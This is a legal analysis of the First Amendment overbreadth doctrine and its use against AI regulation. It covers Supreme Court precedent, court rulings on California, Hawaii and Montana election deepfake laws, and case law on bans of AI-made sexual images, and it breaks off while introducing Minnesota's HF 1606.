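# The First Amendment overbreadth doctrine as an argument against AI regulation

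## How the overbreadth test works

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and judges have built the overbreadth doctrine on that clause. A law is overbroad when it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may lawfully forbid. A court that finds a law overbroad can refuse to enforce it at all, even against people whose conduct the legislature could lawfully punish.

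Opponents of AI regulation now invoke the doctrine against several kinds of legislation. *Kohls v. Bonta* is a challenge to California's laws on election deepfakes (audio, images or video altered or generated so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not). Critics of bans on AI-made sexual images rely on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision. Others argue that bills regulating AI models are overbroad, although courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. Courts developed the overbreadth test in cases that did not involve AI.

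### Why speech gets an easier test

A person can bring an as-applied challenge, claiming that a law is invalid when enforced against particular speech by a particular person, or a facial challenge, claiming that the law is invalid as written. Facial challenges are normally very hard to win. Outside the speech context, the challenger must show either that the law would be valid in no circumstances or that it lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep", meaning a set of constitutional applications. This is partly because courts exist to settle disputes between the people in front of them. In the Supreme Court's *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), Justice White wrote that courts are not "roving commissions" assigned to review the nation's statutes. A person whom a law may validly punish ordinarily cannot challenge it because of how it might treat somebody else.

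Overbreadth departs from the usual rules in two ways. As Justice Barrett explained in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a court may strike down a law that has lawful applications, and may do so at the request of someone to whom the law lawfully applies. The justification is the chilling effect, which occurs when people withhold lawful speech for fear of liability. For example, a satirist who cannot tell whether a sketch would violate a criminal statute may drop it. No prosecution follows, so no judge can rule that the sketch was protected, and the audience never sees it. Courts therefore let a litigant already before them, even an undeserving one, argue on behalf of the people who stayed silent.

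Some laws clearly fail this test. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, cites a 1987 case in which Los Angeles airport's commissioners had banned all "First Amendment activities" on the premises. They wanted to stop people from soliciting travelers, but the ban also covered talking and wearing a campaign button, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck it down.

### *Broadrick* and the word "substantial"

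Most laws restrict some protected speech along with a good deal that the state may forbid, so courts have to decide how much protected speech is too much. The Supreme Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren developed the overbreadth doctrine in the 1960s. Criticism of the doctrine grew inside the Court and culminated in the 1973 *Broadrick* decision, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Broadrick v. Oklahoma*.

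Oklahoma barred its civil servants from raising money for political purposes, running for paid office, or taking part in a campaign except by voting and by expressing opinions "privately". Three employees of a state commission worked on their boss's 1970 re-election campaign. The state charged all three with asking coworkers to help, and two with soliciting money. They conceded that Oklahoma could punish this. But they argued that the law should be struck down entirely because it was so broad that it also reached harmless things such as political buttons and bumper stickers, which the state's personnel board had tried to restrict.

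The employees lost five to four. White wrote that when a law regulates conduct and not merely speech, its overbreadth must "not only be real, but substantial as well", judged against the law's plainly legitimate sweep. Oklahoma's law had a wide legitimate sweep because the state could forbid employees to solicit contributions, manage campaigns or canvass for votes. The majority also accepted state officials' reading of the statute as covering only clearly partisan activity. If the rule on buttons was invalid, someone punished for wearing one could challenge it in a later case. White called facial invalidation "strong medicine", to be used only as a last resort.

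Justice Brennan, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had all but admitted the law covered protected speech and had let it stand anyway. He was right on that point. Because overbreadth must be "substantial," a law can be unconstitutional in some of its applications and still survive a facial challenge. Later decisions require substantial overbreadth in cases of pure speech as well.

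### *Stevens*, *Hansen* and *Moody*

In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court used the test to strike down a federal statute that made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Congress was mainly concerned with "crush videos", in which people torture small animals to death for viewers' sexual gratification. Prosecutors used the statute against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of dogfights. But the statute's definition covered any depiction of someone intentionally wounding or killing a living animal, if the act was illegal where the depiction was made, sold or possessed.

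Chief Justice Roberts, writing for eight justices, gave those words their ordinary meaning, under which wounding and killing need not be cruel. Hunting is illegal in the District of Columbia, so a hunting video sold there could fall under the ban, and the market for hunting magazines and videos was much larger than the market for crush videos. An exception for works of "serious" value did not solve the problem. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court would not uphold a statute because of such a promise, and it concluded that it could not reach the narrower law the government wanted without rewriting the statute.

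Helaman Hansen's overbreadth challenge ultimately failed. He had taken in nearly $2 million by selling more than 450 noncitizens a worthless route to citizenship through "adult adoption". A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to enter or stay in the country unlawfully. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave "encourage" its everyday meaning. Read that way, the law covered much ordinary speech, such as telling an undocumented immigrant about available social services, so the court held it overbroad.

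The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. Barrett gave "encourage or induce" its criminal-law meaning, which is soliciting or assisting a specific unlawful act with the intent to bring it about. That reading removed most of the basis for Hansen's challenge. The law mainly covered conduct such as smuggling people across the border, and Hansen could not point to one prosecution for protected speech in the 70 years since Congress passed the clause's immediate predecessor. His hypotheticals assumed the broad reading that the majority rejected. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the words' ordinary meaning covers a broad category of speech, according to The Federal Docket, a site that summarizes federal rulings.

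Compared with *Stevens*, the case suggests that how a court reads a statute often determines the rest of the overbreadth analysis, and that a defender of a loosely worded law should look for an established legal meaning in its terms before promising to enforce it with restraint.

The last of the three, the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms may filter, prioritize and label what their users post. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws on their face. One appeals court ruled against Florida's law and another upheld Texas's. The justices vacated both judgments, by a vote of 9–0 according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, because neither court had done the analysis properly. Justice Kagan, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court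 sends major internet case back to the lower courts*, objected that everyone had argued about the giant platforms' best-known services and nobody had looked at the full range of activities the laws covered. If the laws also governed direct messages, Gmail or Etsy, the First Amendment analysis might be different there.

So the Court neither upheld nor struck down either law. But Kagan also wrote that a platform's choices about which views to convey are expressive, a passage that challengers of technology laws like to cite. Hudson (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, notes that Justice Alito called most of her opinion "nonbinding dicta" (remarks not needed for the decision).

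### The steps in order

Under *Moody*, a court first works out what the law covers, then compares its unconstitutional applications with the rest. In practice, the test involves more than these two stages.

A court first construes the statute to determine what it covers, what state of mind it requires and whom it binds. A federal court reviewing a state law must take into account authoritative interpretations by state officials, as the Supreme Court did in *Broadrick*, and its own interpretation does not bind the state.

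Next, the court lists the law's applications. These must be realistic, so even an ingenious hypothetical carries little weight if nobody would ever bring the case.

The court then sorts the law's applications into constitutional and unconstitutional ones. Some speech, including fraud, defamation and obscenity, falls outside the First Amendment's ordinary protection. For other speech, the court decides whether the government can justify the restriction, under a standard that depends on the kind of law. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) distinguishes mainly between content-based and content-neutral laws. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message. It normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive means.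 Viewpoint discrimination, which treats speech differently according to the side it takes, is the most suspect form of content regulation. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule. An application that passes the relevant test counts as constitutional, even though it restricts speech.

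The court then weighs the law's unconstitutional applications against its lawful ones. Justice Barrett wrote that the ratio must be "lopsided" for the court to strike the law down. Otherwise, the law stays in force, and people whose speech it wrongly restricts defend themselves case by case.

Finally, the court asks whether it can save all or most of the law. If the text allows, it may read the statute more narrowly, which is called a narrowing construction. Courts usually consider this while interpreting the statute, as the Supreme Court did in resolving *Hansen*. Otherwise, the court may be able to sever the overbroad clause and leave the rest in force. California courts ask whether the clause is grammatically and functionally separable, and whether the legislature would have enacted the rest without it.

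Even a complete victory may now protect fewer people than it used to. In 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court indicated that federal judges generally lack the power to block a federal law or executive order for people who are not parties to the case. As of January 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Kentucky, had not decided whether the same limit applies to state laws.

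### An example with numbers

Suppose a state makes it a crime to impersonate another person online, and people would do so 1,000 times a year. In 950 cases the impersonator is trying to cheat somebody out of money. The other 50 are parody accounts, which the First Amendment protects. Because the law covers only one protected use for every 19 the state may punish, it survives a facial challenge, and the 50 parodists have to assert their rights individually.

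If the law were reworded to also cover fan accounts and role-play, and 800 of the 1,000 uses were protected, protected uses would outnumber frauds by four to one. The law would then be overbroad unless a court could read the words more narrowly or cut the offending clause. The state couldn't enforce an overbroad law against anyone, including the 200 fraudsters, though it might still have other laws against fraud.

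The result is less clear when, for example, a law covers 300 protected uses and 700 unprotected ones. In her opinion, Kagan asks at one point whether a "substantial number" of applications are invalid relative to the legitimate ones, and at another whether the invalid ones "substantially outweigh" the valid. The 300 invalid applications might well be a substantial number relative to 700 valid ones, but they don't outweigh them. The Court has set no percentage, so lawyers on each side can quote the phrase that supports their case.

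Judges weigh these groups rather than count them. They can't count them, because many suits begin before anyone has enforced the law, so the 1,000 is a guess. The unit is also arbitrary, since a parody account with 400 posts could be one use or 400. The uses also differ in importance. *Hansen* compares society's interest in free expression with its interest in the law's valid applications, and a headcount would measure neither. A count could even make a bad law look better because it had silenced people. If 750 of the 800 protected speakers closed their accounts out of fear, a survey of actual behavior would find 50 protected uses and 200 frauds.

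### Who has to prove it

The challenger bears the burden, which has become heavy since *Moody*. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that restricted personalized social media feeds for minors and some default settings on their accounts. NetChoice named six platforms that it thought the law covered and described how three worked, but the court found this insufficient. A feed is probably expressive if it carries out a platform's editorial policy, but probably not if it merely responds to what users click on. The law might also cover ESPN, chess.com or Airbnb, about which the court had no information. The court held that it must presume unchallenged applications constitutional.

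In the impersonation example, suppose a challenger documents 100 of the 1,000 uses and proves that 80 are protected. The court compares those 80 with all 920 other uses, not just with the other 20 that the challenger documented.

The judges conceded that current doctrine may make the required showing "unrealistic". But NetChoice won on one clause, which barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. The judges held that this rule was content-based, failed strict scrutiny, and raised the same constitutional question for every covered site, so a detailed record was unnecessary. They severed the clause and left the rest of the law standing.

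*Ninth Circuit Applies Moody to Bar Facial Constitutional Challenges to California Law*, a 2026 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls this a two-track system, in which judges waive the record when they can easily picture what a clause does and otherwise demand an exhaustive one. The clause on likes also covered "other forms of feedback", which could mean a machine-generated view count or a comment written by a person, and the court never asked whether those deserve the same protection. The Harvard comment also warns that legislators may learn to write needlessly broad laws, because it is harder to map everything a sprawling statute covers. That worry seems fair, since a doctrine meant to limit broad laws would then reward legislators for writing them.

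The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in March 2026 in a separate case with the same name, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, which concerned California's design code for online services that children are likely to use. A trial judge had blocked the whole law, reasoning that its definition of a covered business depended on content. But a business could qualify because many children used it, whatever it published. The state gave examples such as ride-sharing and ticketing services, which NetChoice never squarely addressed. The appeals court lifted the block on the statute as a whole and noted that NetChoice could have brought an as-applied challenge for particular members.

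Individuals face the same demand. In *Doe v. Burlew* (2026), the Sixth Circuit considered a Kentucky law that requires registered sex offenders whose victims were minors to display their full legal names on their social media accounts. Doe, who was convicted of child-pornography offenses in 2015, used X and Reddit anonymously, partly to criticize registration laws. He had received threats. He sought to block all enforcement of the law, not just its application to his own political posts, and a trial judge agreed.

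The appeals court vacated the order because nobody had worked out the law's full range of applications. It was unclear whether a name in the account's bio would be enough, or whether a parent "controls" a child's account. Many users only read, and some platforms already require real names. Kentucky's interest might also be much stronger against a recently released abuser who was using social media to stalk past victims. Doe may still win. The court distinguished an earlier case in which it had struck down a Michigan ban on begging, because that law prohibited a whole category of protected speech and its range of applications needed much less analysis.

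### Whether courts should have the doctrine at all

In his *Hansen* concurrence, Justice Clarence Thomas urged the Court to reconsider overbreadth in a future case, arguing, as SCOTUSblog reports, that the doctrine has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. He also objected that it has judges "speculate about imaginary cases" (quoted in The Federal Docket). In *Moody* he extended his criticism to facial challenges generally, which Hudson quotes him calling "fundamentally at odds with Article III", the part of the Constitution that confines federal courts to actual cases and controversies. On this view, a judge should decide only whether the law may be applied to the person in court.

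In reply, Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky argue in *Chill* (2026) that courts should not focus on the litigant, because chilled speech harms society as a whole and relief for one person does not repair that harm. They would reverse the present presumption, so that a law that chills speech would be facially invalid unless the government showed that as-applied relief was sufficient or that the law survived the appropriate level of scrutiny.

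Defenders of Thomas's position can answer part of this, since a speaker with a credible fear of prosecution can often sue before speaking. But that helps people who have lawyers and are willing to litigate, and the doctrine exists for those who would stay silent rather than sue. The other side is weak on evidence. White described the deterrent effect in *Broadrick* as "at best a prediction", and even Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky complain that the Court has never settled how much chill is enough. For now neither camp has a majority. The justices applied the doctrine in 2023 and 2024, and Thomas joined Barrett's opinion in *Hansen* while writing separately against the doctrine.

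### What overbreadth is not

Rulings on AI laws often mix overbreadth with other objections, and a court may block a law without finding it overbroad.

Vagueness is the defect of a law whose wording does not tell people what it forbids. A perfectly clear law can be overbroad, as the airport ban was. The Ninth Circuit kept parts of California's design code blocked on vagueness grounds in the same 2026 opinion that rejected the facial attack on the whole, because businesses could not tell what was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. (Lost sleep? Hurt feelings?)

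Courts use strict scrutiny to decide whether the government can justify a restriction, and the overbreadth test to decide how much of a law's reach can't be justified. When a clause fails strict scrutiny in every application, as the ban on showing like counts did, a court has no valid applications to weigh against the invalid ones.

Compelled speech is speech that the government requires, such as a mandatory label or report. People who challenge these requirements object to being made to speak. The Congressional Research Service explains that such requirements can trigger strict scrutiny, although courts have upheld some factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures under a more lenient standard.

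## Applying the test to election deepfake laws

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a fake Kamala Harris campaign ad that he titled a parody. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's post sharing the video drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed two bills. AB 2839 restricts people who distribute deceptive election media, while AB 2655 requires large online platforms to act on such material when users report it. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

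### What AB 2839 covers

Judge John Mendez set out the statute's terms in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), which blocked most of the statute. The main clause applies to anyone who knowingly and "with malice" distributes an election communication containing "materially deceptive" content. The content must show a candidate doing or saying something they did not do or say, and be "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Parallel clauses cover fakes of elections officials, elected officials and voting equipment that are reasonably likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

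Content is materially deceptive if someone has digitally created or altered it so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record, whether or not anyone is actually fooled. The definition covers only audio and visual media, so it excludes written lies, but it includes a good deal of parody, because a parody has to resemble its target. The knowledge requirement doesn't exclude parodists, because they know they made the words up.

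The harm doesn't have to happen either. Mendez thought that AI-generated estimates of voter turnout could count as undermining confidence in an election. He later gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please her base and alienate everyone else, so whether it "harms" her depends on who is watching. The candidate clause also allows fakes that flatter a candidate.

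The restrictions apply for 120 days before any California election and, for fakes that don't depict candidates, for 60 days afterward. Mendez gave this time limit no weight. It helps the state less than it might appear to, because overbreadth depends on how much of the speech a law restricts is protected, and the limit exempts protected and unprotected fakes alike. The restrictions also apply when people most want to mock politicians.

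Any recipient of the content can sue for damages and attorney's fees, even against someone who only reposted it. This clause doesn't expand what the law forbids, but it affects which applications are realistic. In *Stevens*, the Supreme Court refused to rely on the government's promise to prosecute only extreme cases. California can't make such a promise about these suits because it doesn't control what viewers file.

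The ban exempts satire only if the video carries a label throughout, in text at least as large as any other text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the frame.

### Which lies a state may punish

California argued that AB 2839 targets knowing falsehoods that do real damage. The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck the law down without a majority opinion. Four justices rejected the idea that falsity by itself takes speech outside the First Amendment, and two more found the law invalid under a more lenient test. The state can still punish fraud, defamation, false statements to officials on official matters and impersonation of a government officer, all of which involve some recognized legal harm. Even Justice Alito, who dissented,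 wrote that in some areas "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth".

California tried to add "tangible harms to electoral integrity" to that list. Mendez answered that the harms in *Alvarez* matched existing legal claims and this one did not. In 2024 he also relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel case, for the point that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That point helps Kohls less than Mendez suggested, because *Sullivan* lets an official recover damages for a defamatory statement the speaker knew was false, and AB 2839's main clause concerns individual candidates.

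Under these rules, a court can sort the law's applications into constitutional and unconstitutional ones. If AB 2839 had been in force in July 2024, its 120-day window would have opened on July 8 and included the Harris video. The video makes a candidate appear to say things she never said, and mockery of that kind could well lose her votes. It is unclear whether a reasonable person would think the video authentic, as the law requires. California told the court in 2024 that a voter could have concluded it was real, but declined at a 2025 hearing to say whether the law covered it. If the law does cover the video, that application is unconstitutional, because the video is political parody and defrauds nobody.

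A state has a strong case for punishing someone who clones a county elections official's voice to tell voters, falsely, that polling day has moved to Wednesday. The lie concerns a checkable fact and can keep people from voting. But AB 2839 may not cover it, because the clause on elections officials requires a likely loss of confidence in the *outcome*, and voters can miss an election because of a false date without doubting the count. The electoral-prospects clause would apply if the cloned voice were a candidate's, telling her own supporters to vote on Wednesday. A text-only notice with the wrong date would probably fall outside the law because it depicts nobody.

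So the statute covers some parody that California can't punish, while missing some versions of the lie that the state could lawfully prohibit. It does have lawful uses. California's legislative findings cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice like Joe Biden's told people not to vote, and a similar call in California could fall under the candidate clause.

### The two *Kohls* orders

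In the October 2024 order, Mendez quoted the *Moody* test at the outset and spent several pages on the statute's scope. He then turned to strict scrutiny, and most of his reasoning concerns whether California could have used less restrictive means, such as counterspeech. He compared the law's applications in one sentence at the end of that discussion, finding that its "legitimate sweep pales in comparison" to its unconstitutional applications. He did not say what the legitimate applications were, and he came close to denying that any existed when he wrote that the statute involved none of the harms recognized in *Alvarez*. Separately, he held that the satire label was compelled speech.

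That is an overbreadth finding, but a thin and preliminary one, because Mendez had to decide only whether Kohls was likely to win. Mendez's strict scrutiny ruling would have supported the injunction on its own.

By August 2025, The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, had joined the case as plaintiffs. Mendez ruled for all three plaintiffs in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He now found viewpoint discrimination as well, because AB 2839 punishes fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that help one. He also held that the law failed strict scrutiny and was unconstitutionally vague.

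California asked Mendez to uphold AB 2839 if its valid applications outweighed the invalid ones. He cited *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks. The Court declined to weigh that ban's applications because the ban discriminated by viewpoint. On this reasoning, a viewpoint-based law is invalid even if it isn't overbroad. Mendez added that AB 2839's unconstitutional applications would "regularly outweigh" its constitutional ones.

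Mendez called the statute unconstitutional "in all of its applications", but a page later he granted that it can be constitutionally applied to defamation or fraud. He didn't label the second passage as a fallback argument, but the reasoning holds up only if it is one, meaning that the law would still restrict too much protected speech even if discrimination didn't settle the matter.

Mendez also stretched *Iancu*, which concerned viewpoint, to cover laws that single out topics. California could fairly object that defamation law, too, punishes only harmful statements. Under his reasoning, the answer is that defamation is an old and narrowly defined exception, and AB 2839 goes well beyond it.

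Both *Kohls* orders rest mainly on strict scrutiny, and the second also on viewpoint discrimination. Someone who cites *Kohls* as an overbreadth precedent is therefore relying on a secondary argument.

### The defense, and the narrower laws

Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counteract. California compared the statute to fraud laws, with voters as the victims. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the state, compared it to laws against impersonating government officials and misusing a person's likeness.

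Mendez answered that fraud requires somebody to rely on the lie and suffer an injury, and that defamation law gives a claim to the person harmed, not to every viewer. AB 2839 requires no injury. The privacy center conceded that the statute "sweeps more broadly" than the laws it had cited. That concession is strong evidence that AB 2839 doesn't fit within an existing exception. It doesn't show that the law is overbroad, because that depends on how much more broadly it sweeps, which neither order tries to measure.

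In the 2025 order, Mendez suggested several narrower laws. California could punish false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could confine the ban to checkable facts such as the time, place or manner of voting, which would clearly cover the false polling date. Or it could limit the right to sue to candidates actually harmed by unprotected falsehoods. He also mentioned measures that restrict no speech, such as fact-checking and public education about AI.

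He was less consistent on labels. In 2024 he wrote that a narrowly tailored labeling rule might be constitutional, and he left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content. In 2025 he struck down that requirement along with the rest of the law, partly because it applied only to candidates portraying themselves.

### Hawaii's overbreadth holding

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. The Babylon Bee challenged the law with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels".

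In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's law (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She ruled mainly that it failed strict scrutiny because Hawaii had not shown that counterspeech, voter education or its existing laws would be inadequate. The state's own expert agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would take more resources than a ban.

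Park then held that the act was also "substantially overbroad". She used *Iancu* more carefully than Mendez did, explaining in a footnote that it clearly makes weighing unnecessary for viewpoint-based laws but that this is less clear for laws that discriminate by content or speaker. She did not find Act 191 viewpoint-based on its face, because it covered helpful fakes as well as harmful ones, so she did the weighing "in an abundance of caution".

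Park read the act to cover anything made with "digital technology", an undefined term that could include a trivial edit to a photograph. The state's lawyer conceded that the act applied to a private message seen by one person. Park also refused to narrow the word "advertisement" to explicit appeals for votes, because she considered the statute's language plain.

Park weighed the two sides only briefly. She pointed to satire, parody and political commentary on one side and quoted Mendez's remark about defamation and fraud on the other. But the state had argued that "much of what Act 191 restricts" was unprotected defamation. If so, the act's plainly legitimate sweep was considerable. Park used the state's argument as evidence that existing law was enough, but did not consider how it affected the balance. *Lopez* is still the strongest of these rulings for opponents seeking an overbreadth precedent,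 though its overbreadth holding is an alternative one.

Commentators have said little about overbreadth. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on a law professors' blog, covers strict scrutiny and vagueness. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calls Hawaii's response "overly broad" but explains the ruling in terms of narrow tailoring. A reader who saw only that phrase could easily mistake it for a reference to the overbreadth doctrine.

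### Montana's label for negative ads

Montana chose a milder rule. Its 2025 law bars certain AI-generated ads within 60 days of an election unless they carry a disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law applies to ads that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, the bill's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, defended it by saying it "just requires disclosure".

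Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and his political committee sent flyers that added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. Three candidates complained to the state's election regulator, which opened an investigation. The day before a court hearing in August 2026, the regulator concluded the flyers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

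Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel anyway on September 16. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a lawyer's summary of the case, reports that she found the law discriminates by content and viewpoint and probably fails strict scrutiny. It reports no overbreadth holding. Montana's law applies to attacks but not to praise, the same one-sidedness that Mendez found in AB 2839, and Watters ruled against it even though a label is a lighter burden. Her order let Bartel's committee run its planned general election ads, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*.

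### Whom a ruling protects

Mendez's 2024 injunction barred California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing most of AB 2839 against anyone. In 2025 the plaintiffs won their facial challenge completely, yet his new injunction bars enforcement only "against the named Plaintiffs". He gave no reason, but he was probably following *Trump v. CASA*, a birthright citizenship case decided two months earlier, in which the Supreme Court limited relief for people outside a lawsuit.

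A judge has found AB 2839 unconstitutional, but no court order protects a California satirist who isn't one of the three plaintiffs, and other judges don't have to follow a trial court's opinion. Even the plaintiffs may not be fully protected, because the injunction binds state officials and the statute also lets private viewers sue. This is a particular problem for the overbreadth doctrine, because after *CASA* the silenced speakers it is meant to protect may gain only an argument to use in their own cases.

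Trial judges have differed on whether to protect only the plaintiffs. Watters cited *CASA* and protected only Bartel and his committee. Five months after Mendez's second order, Park barred Hawaii's officials from enforcing Act 191 at all.

A class action is one way around the limit. *CASA v. Trump* (2026), a later trial court opinion in the citizenship litigation, recounts that the plaintiffs filed a class complaint within hours of the Supreme Court's decision. In August 2025 the trial court certified a class of affected children and blocked the executive order for all of them. Satirists could try the same if they could define a group with similar enough claims. A ruling from an appeals court would also help people outside the case, because trial judges in its region must follow it.

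Otherwise, winning a facial challenge may bring a plaintiff little more immediate relief than winning an as-applied one, which is easier to prove after *Moody*. Challengers still tend to ask for both kinds of relief. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed in August against New Mexico's HB 182, seeks an order against the state's disclaimer rule "facially or as-applied" to the site's own posts.

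### The appeal over AB 2655, and Minnesota

The California law before the Ninth Circuit is AB 2655, the platform law, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's description of the briefs. Mendez ruled against it on August 5, 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He held that Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post, overrides the state law. The institute writes at one point that he never addressed AB 2655, but its account of the appeal contradicts this.

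California appealed on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers answered on March 11, and the institute lists no decision. They argue both overbreadth and Section 230, so the Ninth Circuit could address overbreadth or affirm on Section 230 alone. The institute describes no appeal concerning AB 2839, so the Ninth Circuit might not review Mendez's reasoning on that law.

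Litigation over Minnesota's election deepfake law has raised similar obstacles. X Corp., Musk's social media company, has argued that Section 230 overrides this law too. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law separately in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, resolved that case in February 2026 on standing and delay. A plaintiff needs a credible threat of enforcement to have standing, and one who waits too long undercuts the claim that a preliminary injunction is urgent. The decision therefore supports neither side on whether the law is overbroad.

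## Applying the test to bans on AI-made sexual images

Bans on sexual deepfakes are easier to defend than bans on election deepfakes, because states may lawfully forbid many of the images they target. Even so, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography as overbroad in 2002. Six years later, it upheld part of the law that Congress wrote in response. The results differed mostly because the two laws were drafted differently.

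### *Free Speech Coalition* and *Williams*

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including images of computer-generated children and of adult actors who looked young. Another clause covered material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows minors. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held both clauses overbroad.

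The Court had reasoned in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that child pornography loses First Amendment protection because making it involves abusing a real child. Making a virtual image doesn't involve abusing a child, so the government needed another justification for the ban. It couldn't rely on the exception for obscenity, because the Act didn't require prosecutors to prove that an image was obscene and applied even to works of serious value. Justice Kennedy mentioned *Romeo and Juliet* and the films *Traffic* and *American Beauty* as works whose themes could fall under the ban. The government argued that virtual images feed pedophiles' appetites and let defendants claim that real images are fake. Kennedy replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

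The Court did not rule on a third clause, which covered innocent pictures of real children that someone had altered to look sexual. Nobody had challenged it, and Kennedy remarked that such pictures are closer to those in *Ferber* because they affect real children. AI tools that "undress" a photograph do much the same thing. *Free Speech Coalition* therefore helps those who oppose regulating these tools less than its subject suggests.

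Congress tried again in 2003. One clause of the new law makes it a crime to knowingly advertise, distribute or solicit material in a way that reflects the belief, or is intended to make others believe, that it is obscene child pornography or child pornography showing an actual minor. Michael Williams, who had offered in a chat room to trade pictures of his toddler daughter, argued that the clause was overbroad. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed, seven to two, in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

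The new clause applied to offers and requests, and the Court held that offers to engage in illegal transactions have no First Amendment protection. Someone who openly offered virtual, non-obscene pictures did not break the law. The knowledge and belief requirements protected people who did not know what they were passing on. They also kept the clause from covering the film examples because, as Justice Scalia observed, ordinary viewers don't believe that mainstream movies show actual children having sex. *Williams* upheld only this clause. The 2003 law also replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" in its definition of computer-generated child pornography, and the Court did not decide whether the new wording was narrow enough.

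### *Casillas* and images of adults

For images of adults, the closest precedent is *State v. Casillas* (2020), which concerned a Minnesota law against sharing intimate images without consent. Michael Casillas had used an ex-girlfriend's passwords to obtain sexual images of her and shared one. The state's court of appeals struck the law down as overbroad, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed, holding that the law survived strict scrutiny.

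To break that law, a person must share the image intentionally and know, or have reason to know, that the person shown doesn't consent and had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was made or obtained. The consent requirement excludes images that couples and professional models agree to share, and the privacy requirement excludes photographs of people who undress in public. Exemptions protect medical and educational uses and images that serve a legitimate public interest, which covers much journalism. Each element removes protected uses that a challenger could otherwise have counted toward overbreadth. "Reason to know" is only a negligence standard, but someone who reasonably believes that the subject agreed commits no crime.

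### What HF 1606 covers

Minnesota's 2026 law on AI "nudification", HF 1606, has few of these limits. Three women told a House committee that a man they trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. The bill then passed with one vote against it across both chambers.

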